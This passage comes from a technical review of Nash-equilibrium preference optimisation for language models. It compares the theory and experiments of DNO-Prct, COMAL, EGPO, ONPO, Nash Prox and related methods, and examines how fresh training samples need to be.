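**The starting policy.** DNO starts from a uniform policy, which for a language model would mean writing random tokens. DNO-Prct starts from a fine-tuned model, which is almost certainly better. In the bound for exact SPO, this change replaces the logarithm of the number of responses with $\ln(1/\pi_1(y))$, where $\pi_1$ is the starting policy and $y$ is the strongest challenger. If the starting model gives that challenger a probability of $e^{-100}$, guaranteeing an exploitability of 0.05 takes 20,000 exact updates, compared with 235,000 from a uniform policy. Both numbers are far larger than the three approximate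 updates in the main experiments.

The first round of the original run produced about 61,000 pairs, enough for 950 updates, all from responses that the student wrote before the first update. DNO measures win rates against the starting policy throughout a round, so using these older responses doesn't by itself contradict it. Coverage is probably poorer, though, because responses that become common late in the round may be missing from the data.

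Pairs reused from earlier rounds keep their old labels. These labels remain valid if the annotator's scores are a fixed reward, but if the scores stand for win rates against the current policy, the labels can become wrong as the policy changes.

DNO can train on pairs from any source, but it should estimate win rates against responses from the current policy. In the algorithm as written, each student response is compared with four other student responses and one teacher response, so the comparison with the teacher counts for a fifth of its estimated win rate.

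The proof covers the average of all the policies, but DNO-Prct returns a single checkpoint. Rosset and colleagues rely instead on each round improving on the last, but if the policies cycle, each one can beat the one before it without any overall progress.

### The original results

The original 2024 experiments started from Orca-2.5, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B. The main run split the roughly 60,000 prompts in UltraFeedback evenly across three rounds. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo was both the opponent and the judge. GPT-4 Turbo was also the teacher and the annotator during training.

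The comparisons included two restricted versions of the method. SPIN (Self-Play Fine-Tuning) uses no annotator and always treats the teacher's response as the winner. DNO-Restrictive uses the annotator but keeps only the pairs in which the annotator prefers the teacher's response.

| Method | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.8% | 7.0% | 1,174 |
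| More fine-tuning on preferred responses | 11.6% | 8.0% | 1,420 |
| SPIN | 16.2% | 16.1% | 1,922 |
| Offline DPO | 19.5% | 18.2% | 1,884 |
| DNO-Restrictive | 21.6% | 19.2% | 1,795 |
| DNO-Prct | 22.6% | 25.0% | 2,228 |

DNO-Prct came first on both measures, but controlling for length cuts its lead over offline DPO from 6.8 points to 3.1, and its lead over DNO-Restrictive from 5.8 to 1.0. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 grades out of 10, SPIN scored slightly higher than DNO-Prct (7.55 against 7.48).

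Rosset and colleagues conclude that the student must be able to learn from beating its teacher. In the last round, the student's response beat the teacher's in 64% of new pairs. The selection rule inflates this share, because a student win needs only a one-point gap while a teacher win needs a two-point gap. The one-point lead over DNO-Restrictive is also weak evidence for such a firm conclusion.

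Another comparison gives better evidence for training in rounds. Rosset and colleagues pooled the pairs from all three rounds, shuffled them and trained the starting model on them once. The resulting model scored 18.6% after length control, four points below DNO-Prct, although its MT-Bench score of 7.70 was higher.

In a single pass of offline DPO, training on only the 42,000 pairs that passed the filter for a clear score gap gave a raw win rate of 11.6%, compared with 9.6% for training on all 63,000 pairs.

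A larger run used 600,000 prompts over six rounds and reached a length-controlled win rate of 33.1%. Rosset and colleagues describe this as a gain of 26 points, from 7% to 33%, but the 7% is a raw win rate. The length-controlled gain was 22.3 points.

More prompts alone seem to have helped little. After three rounds and about 300,000 prompts, the larger run reached 21.8%, slightly below the smaller run at the same stage. Most of its advantage came from the later rounds, which fits Rosset and colleagues' suspicion that the number of rounds matters more than the amount of data in each. On MT-Bench, however, the larger run peaked at 7.42 after two rounds and finished at 6.97, barely above the starting model's 6.88.

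In the main run, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school-level maths problems, fell from 63.5% to 54.2%, but the average over six benchmarks rose from 65.2% to 67.5%.

The student's responses to training prompts also became much longer, going from an average of 162 words at the start to 671 after one round, then 361 after two. Rosset and colleagues think the spike wasted computation on a spurious signal, and say they had no good way to control it.

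In the larger run, each round cost about $6,000 for sampling and about $34,000 for GPT-4's annotations. Six rounds therefore cost roughly $240,000, excluding training.

### The independent re-implementation

Tsai and colleagues, then at the chip-design software company Synopsys, ran their experiments in the second half of 2024 and published them in 2026. They found no earlier independent re-implementation of the method. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 on UltraFeedback for three rounds, updating only small matrices added to each model. They used GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo as teacher, annotator and judge, and it was also the main opponent, so their scores aren't comparable with the original ones.

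Each cell below gives the length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o, followed by the average response length in characters:

| Model | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% (2,237) | 6.8% (1,375) |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% (2,173) | 7.1% (1,465) |
| DNO-Prct, round 1 | 39.0% (3,281) | 9.9% (2,424) |
| DNO-Prct, round 2 | 41.6% (3,626) | 13.6% (5,365) |
| DNO-Prct, round 3 | 45.3% (3,786) | 18.4% (7,506) |
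| Larger model from the same family | 41.4% (1,873) | 23.1% (1,464) |

The basic result therefore holds for two more models. Llama 3.1 8B ranked above Llama 3.1 70B, but the two were never compared directly, and only the 8B model had been trained on GPT-4o's responses and scores.

The results are more mixed against GPT-4-0613, an older version of GPT-4. Llama scored 66.4% with offline DPO. With DNO-Prct, it scored 61.4% after one round, 64.9% after two and 70.2% after three, passing offline DPO only then. Mistral's score fell slightly in the third round.

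The annotator doesn't have to be a proprietary model. The smaller Llama kept 62% of its length-controlled gain against GPT-4o when Llama 3.1 70B scored the responses, and Mistral kept 82% when Mistral Large 2 scored them. Tsai and colleagues did not record which model supplied the teacher's responses in these runs, so the results apply only to scoring.

The starting policy mattered for Mistral. When Tsai and colleagues first fine-tuned each model on UltraFeedback's top-rated responses, Llama still reached 44.9% after three rounds, but Mistral reached 12.6% instead of 18.4%. The fine-tuning had made Mistral slightly worse, probably because many of those responses came from weaker, older models.

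Answers again grew longer, more than fivefold for Mistral, even though the rubric rewards concision. About 5% of Llama's final answers reached or nearly reached the 4,096-token limit. Hard labels may contribute, since training can keep lowering the loss by amplifying any feature that separates winners from losers, but neither study tested this.

The whole procedure took about 126,000 GPT-4o calls and 35 to 45 hours, with four A100 GPUs for generation and training. A small team could run it, at least for models of this size.

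### What the ablations show

Tsai and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Llama with GPT-4o as annotator. These runs used a different configuration from the main ones, so they have their own baseline:

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
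| Teacher always wins (the SPIN rule) | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
| No reuse of earlier pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

Each removal lowers the length-controlled score by 6 to 9 points. The run in the last row also started from a fine-tuned model. Dropping the earlier pairs lowered the score by 9.9 points compared with a run that had the same start.

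Removing the teacher's responses, however, changes the raw win rate by less than one point, and the SPIN rule slightly improves it. Length control usually lowers the score of a model that writes long answers, but here it raised the score of the run with the longest answers. Tsai and colleagues had not checked whether the correction works for answers this long, so the apparent value of these components depends partly on an untested adjustment. The support for reusing earlier pairs is somewhat firmer, because doing so also improved the raw rate by 3.5 points in the matched comparison.

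Implementation details could matter as much as the components. One run used the same two-point score gap as the full method, but it belonged to a separate set of runs with its own code and a cap on training steps. It scored 37.7%, 6.2 points lower than the full method. Each configuration ran only once, so it is unclear how much of any difference comes from chance.

Two other settings hardly affected the length-controlled win rate. It was 44.9%, 46.0%, 43.9% and 44.2% with one, three, five and seven student responses per prompt. As the required score gap rose from one point to five, the win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, although the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 to 1,815, which is enough for only about 57 updates at 32 pairs per update.

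The method worked about as well with only one student response and one teacher response per prompt. In that setting there are no other student responses to compare against, so the data contain no estimate of a win rate against the current policy. The gain in these runs therefore probably didn't come from an accurate estimate of the win-rate reward.

The result for score gaps is weaker evidence for the same conclusion. A stricter filter did not help, as it should have if the error from hard labels were a serious problem. But the stricter filter also leaves fewer pairs and therefore fewer updates, which could have hidden a benefit.

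### Is it more than iterative DPO?

Rosset and colleagues accept that DNO-Prct is a form of iterative DPO and say the similarity is deliberate. They claim that "a meticulously designed iterative DPO algorithm" could approach the equilibrium of any preference function. They add that the general DNO framework is broader because it allows other sampling schemes and a penalty towards a fixed reference policy.

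Other researchers mostly emphasise how similar the practical algorithm is to DPO. Wang and colleagues say it closely resembles iterative or online DPO, and Wu and colleagues object that iterative DPO has not been proven to reach the Nash equilibrium. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) lists DNO and DNO-Prct as separate objectives.

There is a real connection between iterative DPO and the equilibrium, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose each round resets the reference to the current policy $\pi_t$, trains on random pairs of that policy's own responses, and labels each pair with a single verdict. For a tabular policy, the push on response $y$ at the start of the round is proportional to

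$$\pi_t(y)\,\Big(r_t(y)-\tfrac12\Big)$$

This initial push is zero for every response only if all the win rates equal one half, in which case a policy that gives every response some probability is an equilibrium. The DPO loss is convex in the table's scores, so a policy with no initial push is already at the minimum and does not move. Plain iterative DPO can therefore stop changing only at an equilibrium. Online DPO with a fixed reference generally settles elsewhere.

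Training can fail to reach the equilibrium even when the equilibrium is a fixed point of the updates. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He et al., 2026) analyses repeated exact IPO updates and finds similar behaviour for DPO. If the current policy fully replaces the reference at every update and preferences form a symmetric rock-paper-scissors cycle, the policy keeps oscillating around the equilibrium, even when the updates are small. Mixing in responses from a fixed uniform source doesn't stop the oscillation as long as some responses come from the current policy. Keeping part of the original reference can restore stability if the updates are small enough.

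If preferences instead follow a consistent ranking, and are stronger between responses further apart in it, the policy ends up always giving the top response. Chen and colleagues treat this collapse as a failure, but it is also the solution to the unregularised game, because the top response is a Condorcet winner. DNO-Prct could therefore lose variety because it is optimising its objective faithfully.

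The simulations ran for 3,000 rounds on tables of four responses, so they are weak evidence of what happens in three rounds with a language model. The cyclic tables also came from choosing a random quality criterion for each pair, which itself tends to create cycles.

The calculation also shows that the link to the equilibrium comes from using the policy's own samples and resetting the reference, which plain iterative DPO does too. DNO-Prct differs by adding teacher responses, selecting pairs by score and reusing old pairs. These changes affect how much training raises or lowers the probability of each response, and can make the policy settle away from the equilibrium. Yet in the ablations, teacher responses and reused pairs are among the components that account for most of the length-controlled gain.

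Ranking responses by pairwise win rates could have strengthened the link between Direct Nash Optimization and its practical version. Rosset and colleagues name this among the design choices that help the method handle general preferences. But in their experiments they ranked responses by rubric scores, as did Tsai and colleagues, and neither study compared the two kinds of ranking or tested the method on preferences known to contain cycles.

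As run so far, DNO-Prct is best described as iterative DPO with carefully chosen data. It is also unclear whether it is a better version of iterative DPO. Tsai and colleagues ran online DPO on Llama with little tuning, and it finished at 29.9%, below the untrained model's 31.7%, but they draw no conclusion from this. They also had no baseline that only fine-tuned the student on GPT-4o's responses, so their results can't separate the benefit of preference training from the benefit of seeing a stronger model's answers.

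## Can the final model, not an average of models, be shown to reach the equilibrium?

The proofs for SPO and SPPO cover only the average iterate, but the experiments return a single model. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes, so storing a model for each of the 235,000 updates in SPO's worst-case bound would require nearly four petabytes.

Three rounds of training would leave only a few models to mix, but the untrained starting model would then produce a large share of the responses. A developer could train one new model to imitate the mixture, though the proof wouldn't cover the errors that imitation adds. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) say in *COMAL* that they know of no one who has averaged language models in this way.

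Nash-MD and INPO have proofs that the final policy reaches the equilibrium, but only for the regularised game. Later methods try to reach that equilibrium faster, or to reach the equilibrium of the original game.

### Playing against the next policy

In the earlier three-response cycle, SPO's exact update moved away from the equilibrium. It measured win rates against the policy it was about to leave. Suppose it used win rates against the policy it was about to reach:

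$$\pi_{k+1}(y)=\frac{1}{Z_k}\,\pi_k(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_{k+1})}{\eta}\Big)$$

This is the proximal point method, which dates from the 1970s. Its solution is the equilibrium of a regularised game with $\pi_k$ as the reference policy. Since a policy beats itself half the time, taking logarithms and averaging over $\pi_{k+1}$ gives $\log Z_k=\frac{1}{2\eta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\,\|\,\pi_k)$. An equilibrium $\pi^\star$ of the original game wins at least half the time against any policy, so

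$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_{k+1})-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^\star\|\pi_k)=\log Z_k-\frac{\mathcal{P}(\pi^\star\succ\pi_{k+1})}{\eta}\le-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{k+1}\|\pi_k)$$

Every step therefore brings the policy closer to the equilibrium, whatever $\eta$ is. The difficulty is that $\pi_{k+1}$ appears on both sides of the update. Fortunately, a rough forecast of it can be enough. Starting from (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) with $\eta=0.5$, at a distance of 0.240 from the equilibrium, one update gives:

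| Opponent used for the win rates | Next policy $(a,b,c)$ | Distance to equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Current policy (SPO) | (0.664, 0.218, 0.118) | 0.259 |
| SPO's next policy, as a forecast | (0.648, 0.220, 0.133) | 0.225 |
| The actual next policy | (0.645, 0.224, 0.131) | 0.224 |

### A moving anchor

One way to solve the proximal update is with an inner loop. The algorithm holds an anchor policy fixed, trains the current policy until it reaches the equilibrium of the game regularised towards that anchor, then moves the anchor to that equilibrium and repeats. COMAL and MPO, the method in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024), both work this way.

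Both papers prove that the inner loop converges linearly, meaning that each update removes a constant fraction of the remaining distance. They also prove that the sequence of anchors converges to an equilibrium of the original game, but they give no rate.

COMAL's proof assumes that some equilibrium gives positive probability to every response the starting model can produce. A language model gives every string of tokens some probability, so the assumption fails if even one string loses to all others.

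To save memory, the practical version of MPO takes the opponent's responses from the frozen anchor instead of the current policy, which changes the part of the method the proof depends on. Training against one anchor to the optimum would produce the anchor policy reweighted by its own win rates, which is SPO's update. Stopping early makes the step smaller, but the opponent is still the frozen anchor.

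Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B on safety prompts for three rounds. GPT-4o preferred the final model in 79.5% of comparisons with the starting model, preferred the starting model in 9.6%, and rated the rest as ties. A model trained on the same number of prompts but against a fixed opponent won only 30.1% and lost 15.7%. This is good evidence that updating the opponent helps, but SPO also updates its opponent, so the result is little evidence of last-iterate convergence.

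COMAL's experiment is closer to its theory because the inner solver, INPO, keeps its opponents up to date. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations, each taking about five hours on eight GPUs. Most experiments run only about three iterations.

Even so, they describe moving the anchor only once, after 12 iterations, whereas the proof requires an unlimited number of moves. The steps were also much too large for the proof. At the initial anchor penalty of about 0.0007, the inner-loop theorem requires a step penalty of at least 750, but the experiment used 0.002. Following the theorem would have been impractical, because the guaranteed progress per update would be less than a millionth of the remaining distance.

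COMAL kept improving until its sixth pass over the prompts, while INPO with a fixed reference began to decline after the fifth. The best COMAL checkpoint beat the best checkpoint of the most similar INPO run 51.3% of the time, which is within sampling error of 50% for a test of about 800 prompts. COMAL's lead was larger between final checkpoints, the comparison that matters for a last-iterate method.

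### A look-ahead step

*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* replaces the inner loop with a single forecast. It aims at the regularised equilibrium and starts from the same blend $\tilde\pi_t$ of the current and reference policies as Nash-MD:

$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_t)}{\eta}\Big),\qquad \pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\tilde\pi_t(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{\mathcal{P}(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2})}{\eta}\Big)$$

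The first formula is INPO's exact update. EGPO uses the result only as an opponent, then starts again from the blend to make the actual update.

With exact win rates, the distance to the regularised equilibrium is multiplied by $1-\beta/\eta$ at each update. This is eventually faster than Nash-MD's rate of $1/T$, but the theorem requires $\eta\ge\beta+2N+1$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses, so the guaranteed convergence slows as $N$ grows. With $\beta=0.1$, halving the distance takes about 49 updates for three responses and more than $10^{511}$ for $10^{510}$ responses.

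Nash-MD's bound doesn't depend on $N$, so it is far stronger than EGPO's at the scale of a language model. EGPO's dependence on $N$ may be an artefact of its proof. The EGPO paper also claims that about $1/\varepsilon$ updates bring the duality gap of the original game below $\varepsilon$, but this count omits another factor of $N$ that comes from the step size.

Noise in the win rates adds an error of up to $4\sigma^2\log(3N)/\beta$, where $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. More training doesn't reduce this error. At $\beta=0.1$, limiting it to 0.01 in a three-response game takes about 2,200 verdicts per response for each half of an update. With $10^{510}$ responses, it takes about 1.2 million verdicts per response.

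EGPO's practical advantage is that it needs no inner optimisation. Each half of the update is a single gradient step on a version of the online IPO loss, and for a tabular policy this reproduces the formulas above exactly. However, the equivalence holds only if the two responses being trained on are drawn uniformly from all responses. Sampling them from the policy would instead move each response's score in proportion to its current probability, as in an ordinary policy gradient.

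*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* objects that uniform sampling is impractical when the actions are sentences. Almost every uniformly random string of tokens is gibberish. To approximate uniform sampling over meaningful responses, the EGPO experiment sampled from the current policy at a temperature of 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position.

This is a poor approximation. A temperature of 2 changes the probabilities of two tokens from 90% and 10% to 75% and 25%. After 100 such choices, the most likely response is still $3^{100}$ (about $5\times10^{47}$) times as probable as the least likely one.

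The experiment used a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, with a classifier of the same size as both annotator and judge. EGPO's two best checkpoints beat those of the version without a look-ahead in 56% to 58% of comparisons, Nash-MD's in 53% to 56% and MPO's in 51% to 53%. The fixed reference and up-to-date opponents match the theory. The experiment could not meet the proof's conditions on uniform sampling and step size, so although the look-ahead may well have helped, it did not do so for the reason given in the proof.

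The paper also describes its results as showing non-transitive preferences, because MPO beat Nash-MD directly but did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy. However, both models beat the reference, so the results don't form a cycle, and every comparison agrees with ranking MPO first, Nash-MD second and the reference last.

### Optimistic updates

EGPO has to sample from two opponents per update. Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization (ONPO), from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, avoids this by extrapolating from the previous round's win rates. They write the update in two steps with an auxiliary policy, which combine into

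$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)\exp\!\Big(\frac{2r_t(y)-r_{t-1}(y)}{\eta}\Big)$$

If a response's win rate rose from 50% to 55% in the last round, for example, the update treats it as 60%.

ONPO's own theorem covers only the average policy. It improves SPO's rate from $1/\sqrt T$ to $1/T$, which cuts the number of updates needed for an exploitability of 0.05 with $10^{510}$ responses from about 235,000 to 47,000. (The printed bound contains $\sqrt D$, where $D$ is the largest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof supports this only when $D$ is small, so the 47,000 uses $D$ instead.)

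In *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove that the final policy produced by optimistic multiplicative weights converges linearly to an equilibrium of the original game, with no reference penalty, after an initial phase. The method's exact update is the same as ONPO's. Earlier proofs required the equilibrium to be unique and had far worse constants.

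Their theorem assumes that some equilibrium gives every response positive probability. This is false whenever there is a Condorcet winner, so with two responses it is true only if they tie exactly. The guaranteed rate is also proportional to the cube of the smallest equilibrium probability. With $10^{510}$ responses, that probability is at most $10^{-510}$, so the guarantee is practically empty.

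Chen and colleagues tested optimistic multiplicative weights on synthetic games with 10 and 100 responses but lacked the computing resources to train a language model. In the games with 10 responses, the final policy converged linearly, as predicted. ONPO has the same update but failed to converge in their games, almost certainly because of how it was implemented. ONPO solved each regression approximately with ten inner steps, while optimistic multiplicative weights used EGPO's single-step method with uniform sampling, which is easy with only 100 responses.

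Zhang and colleagues trained language models with ONPO. On AlpacaEval 2.0, ONPO scored 42.8% to INPO's 35.3% with Mistral-7B-Instruct, and 48.6% to 44.2% with a supervised Llama-3-8B. On Arena-Hard, INPO was slightly ahead with Llama, at 37.0% to 36.4%.

These runs kept the opponents current but did not meet most of the theorem's other conditions. They lasted three rounds for Mistral and five for Llama, selected pairs with a knockout tournament, and returned the last policy. They also used $\eta=0.01$, while the theorem requires $\eta$ to be at least 2.

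The gain may simply come from the method being, over three rounds, mostly an extra training pass on the last batch. Unrolling the updates shows that the final policy is the starting policy reweighted by the win rates from all rounds, with the last round counted twice. Zhang and colleagues do not report comparing the method with INPO given the same extra pass.

### Nash Prox and networks with shared parameters

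All these last-iterate proofs treat the policy as a freely adjustable table. *Proximal Point* instead analyses policies whose responses share parameters, starting with online IPO. Its main assumption is a form of gradient dominance:

$$\|\text{gradient}\|^2+\varepsilon_{\mathrm{PL}}\;\ge\;2m\times\text{regularised exploitability}$$

An exploitable policy must therefore have a sizeable gradient, so training can't stall at one. The term $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{PL}}$ allows for a network that can't represent the ideal update perfectly. The proof also requires the policy and the gradient to change smoothly with the parameters, and the gradient estimates to have limited noise and bias.

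Under these assumptions and the stability condition given earlier, $\beta m\ge G^2$, exact gradients reduce exploitability linearly, down to a floor set by $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{PL}}$.

The proof needs growing batches because the opponent changes, which is also the reason for the stability condition. In training on a fixed objective, noise adds an error proportional to the square of the step size, so smaller steps are enough to remove it. With a changing opponent, the error is proportional to the step size itself. Progress per step is too, so smaller steps don't help, and the algorithm has to average over more comparisons.

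In the simplest setting, with one prompt and a tabular policy, halving the target exploitability doubles the number of updates required and quadruples the number of comparisons. With many prompts and a suitable shared parametrisation, halving it requires 4 times as many updates and 16 times as many comparisons.

In the one-prompt case, the minimum $\beta$ depends on the reference policy's smallest response probability. That probability is tiny for long responses, so the minimum $\beta$ could be far above any value used in practice.

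To remove this minimum, the paper adds a proximal outer loop. Each outer step $k$ solves

$$\max_\pi\min_{\pi'}\;\mathcal{P}_\beta(\pi\succ\pi')-\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)+\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

The fixed reference policy inside $\mathcal{P}_\beta$ determines which equilibrium the method reaches, while the previous policy $\pi_k$ stabilises training. The stability condition now applies to $\beta+\eta$ instead of $\beta$, so a developer can satisfy it by raising $\eta$ without changing the final equilibrium.

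The drawback is slower progress, since each outer step is guaranteed to shrink the distance only by a factor of $1+\beta/(2\eta)$. At $\eta=10\beta$, this is just under 5% per step, so halving the distance takes about 14 outer steps. Errors in solving the inner games also leave a residual distance. COMAL's outer loop is similar but drops the fixed reference, so it targets the original game.

The practical version, Nash Prox, merges the two loops. Up to a constant factor, its loss for a pair of responses from the current policy is

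$$\Big(\beta\,h_{\mathrm{ref}}+\eta\,h_{\mathrm{anchor}}-\big(p-\tfrac12\big)\Big)^2$$

where $p$ is the preference for the first response, and each $h$ measures how far the policy has shifted towards that response relative to the reference or the anchor. Setting $\eta=0$ gives online IPO. Instead of moving the anchor after each solved game, Nash Prox updates it continuously as a moving average of the network's parameters, like the opponent in Nash-EMA-PG. Here, however, the weight on the newest parameters shrinks during training, as $\kappa_t=1/(ct+1)$.

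With $c=0.3$, the value in the main synthetic experiment, the anchor moves a quarter of the way toward the new parameters at step 10 but only 0.3% of the way at step 1,000. This slowdown imitates longer inner loops.

That experiment used a neural policy on randomly generated games whose preferences don't fit the Bradley–Terry model. Averaged over 25 runs, Nash Prox reached lower exploitability than online IPO, online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO. Online DPO diverged, and EGPO's look-ahead wasn't enough to stabilise the network. This is the clearest evidence that the extra anchor works, because the games were small enough to measure exploitability directly.

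In the Gemma-3-4B test, Nash Prox beat online IPO 56.3% of the time and online DPO 53.4% of the time, each with a margin of error of 1.7 points. The annotator had 2 billion parameters, and the judge was the much larger Gemma-3-27B. EGPO and Nash-MD were too slow to include. EGPO was slow because its code kept unloading and reloading the optimiser, so a better implementation could make a comparison with EGPO feasible.

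This experiment follows its proof more closely than the other experiments follow theirs. Training uses pairs from the current policy without selecting the best and worst, keeps the reference fixed, and takes gradient steps on a network, which the theory covers. But it uses a moving average instead of solving the inner games, and the main description of Nash Prox gives no schedule for increasing the batch size.

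Nobody has shown that gradient dominance holds for a language model. The paper verifies it for networks in which every change to the parameters noticeably changes the policy. The training used LoRA, which adjusts a model by adding the product of two small matrices to its weights. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the policy unchanged, so LoRA violates that condition. Gradient dominance could still hold with LoRA, but the paper's proof does not apply.

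### Games with several opponents

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* changes the game so that each policy competes with a population of opponents. A penalty keeps each policy close to a reference model.

Adding players doesn't change the symmetric equilibrium if a policy's payoff is its average win rate against the others. When the others all use the same policy, every response has the same payoff as in the two-player game. The extra players matter if their policies differ, for instance if some are past checkpoints. Averaging over past opponents can steady the win-rate reward, but it doesn't extend a guarantee about the average policy to the final model.

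### Solving a small game for each prompt

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) avoids training. For each prompt, its Best-of-Nash method samples $N$ responses from an existing model, compares every pair with a preference model, and computes the exact equilibrium of the resulting $N\times N$ game by linear programming. It then draws its answer from that equilibrium. The method doesn't need the model's weights, so it also works with models available only through an API.

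Their second method, Nash Mirror Descent, replaces linear programming with the same optimistic update as ONPO and returns the average of its policies. These policies are easy to average because each is just a list of $N$ probabilities. With 64 responses, about 830 rounds guarantee an exploitability of 0.01 within the sampled game, and each round is a small matrix calculation. Most of the computation goes into the 2,016 comparisons, and every new prompt needs its own set.

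The guarantee against responses outside the sample is much weaker. Hosseini and colleagues bound the duality gap of Best-of-Nash by $3\varepsilon C$. Here $\varepsilon$ is the preference model's typical error, and $C$, the worst-case coverage, is one divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. The bound holds only if $N$ is larger than $C$, which is impossible for a language model. They also prove that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on $\varepsilon C$ in the worst case.

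A weaker guarantee does hold, which is that no sampled response beats the computed policy more than half the time, according to the preference model. The guarantee covers only sampled responses, but if the base model gives a certain kind of strong answer 5% of the time, 64 samples have a 96% chance of including at least one.

Both methods clearly improved on the base model across three preference datasets, and they matched a fine-tuned model on Reddit summaries. The equilibrium they compute is exact or nearly exact, but only for the responses that the base model produced.

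## How fresh must the sampled responses be?

Nearly all the proofs so far assume that the opponent's responses come from the current policy. Using older responses saves time, because some GPUs can generate text while others update the model. Experiments suggest that a dataset fixed before training is usually much worse than the policy's own samples, but that samples a few updates old work about as well as new ones. How old samples can be before results get worse depends on the loss, the learning rate and the model.

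### Fixed datasets against fresh samples

The best-known controlled comparison is Tang, Guo and colleagues' *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), which used the IPO loss throughout. An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model, standing in for human judgment, labelled one set of response pairs for each task. The offline version trained the policy directly on these pairs. The online version used the same pairs to train a 770-million-parameter preference model, which then labelled fresh samples from the current policy.

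The online version therefore had no extra information about the golden model's preferences. Even so, its policies reached a higher peak win rate against a fixed baseline on all four tasks, and they generally won more often at the same KL distance from the starting model. Tuning is unlikely to explain the result, because Tang and colleagues pooled several settings for offline training and used only one for online training.

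They then tested five possible explanations. One was that the online policy simply saw a wider range of responses. To test this, they saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. This barely helped, except on a task built from chatbot conversations. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, so the timing of the data must matter. Performance stayed level under light shuffling, then fell sharply as the shuffling increased.

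Better data didn't close the gap either. Offline training on pairs generated by the finished online policy improved only slightly on the starting model, although IPO's theory predicts a policy better than the one that generated the data. Tang and colleagues suspect the theory fails here because it assumes the data could include any response. Pairs with at least one response from the starting model worked better, probably because they were close to on-policy when training began.

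A policy trained with IPO can also rank two responses by how much training has raised the probability of each. Offline policies ranked 60% to 70% of the dataset's pairs correctly, while online policies ranked about half or fewer correctly. Surprisingly, the online policies still wrote better responses, and among offline runs, ranking accuracy had little relation to win rate. Offline training tended to lower the probability of both responses in a pair but lowered the loser's more, which improves the ranking without making good responses more common.

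Replacing IPO with plain fine-tuning on the winner of each pair left a gap between online and offline training on two of three tasks. But with this loss, the shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the range of responses may matter more for some losses than for others.

Finally, Tang and colleagues increased the policy from 770 million parameters to 3 billion and 11 billion. On two of three tasks, the gap between online training and training on shuffled online data shrank considerably as the policy grew. The gap between online and ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly. The larger policies were trained with smaller batches and for fewer steps, and all of them were T5 models, which are now very old.

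### Synchronising less often

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested setups ranging from fixed data to fresh samples. They generated responses with a separate copy of the model, which they updated every $s$ training steps. Setting $s=1$ gives fully online training, and never updating the copy gives offline training.

They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two tasks. On maths problems, a program checked the final answer. On WildChat, a collection of real chatbot requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the responses. They also ran Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that samples a group of responses to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the group average. The last two columns use GPT-4o as judge:

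| Method | $s$ | Math500 | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | 39.3% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
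| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

On maths, synchronising every 100 steps ($s=100$) caused no measurable loss in performance. On WildChat, $s=100$ was too unstable to use, and $s=10$ scored 7.4 points below online DPO on Arena-Hard. The difference was only 0.7 points with an older version of GPT-4 as judge, so it is unclear how much a ten-step interval hurts performance. Offline DPO performed far worse on both tasks.

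The two tasks used different learning rates and other settings, so we can't tell from the table whether maths itself tolerates more lag. In the maths runs, online DPO's responses became extremely short unless Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference model along with the generating copy. They ran GRPO only at $s=1$, so these results don't show how well it works with old samples.

### Generating and training at the same time

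Ordinary on-policy training alternates between generating a batch of responses and training on it, and the hardware for one job often sits idle during the other. Asynchronous training runs both jobs at once, so the model usually trains on responses that an earlier version of it generated.

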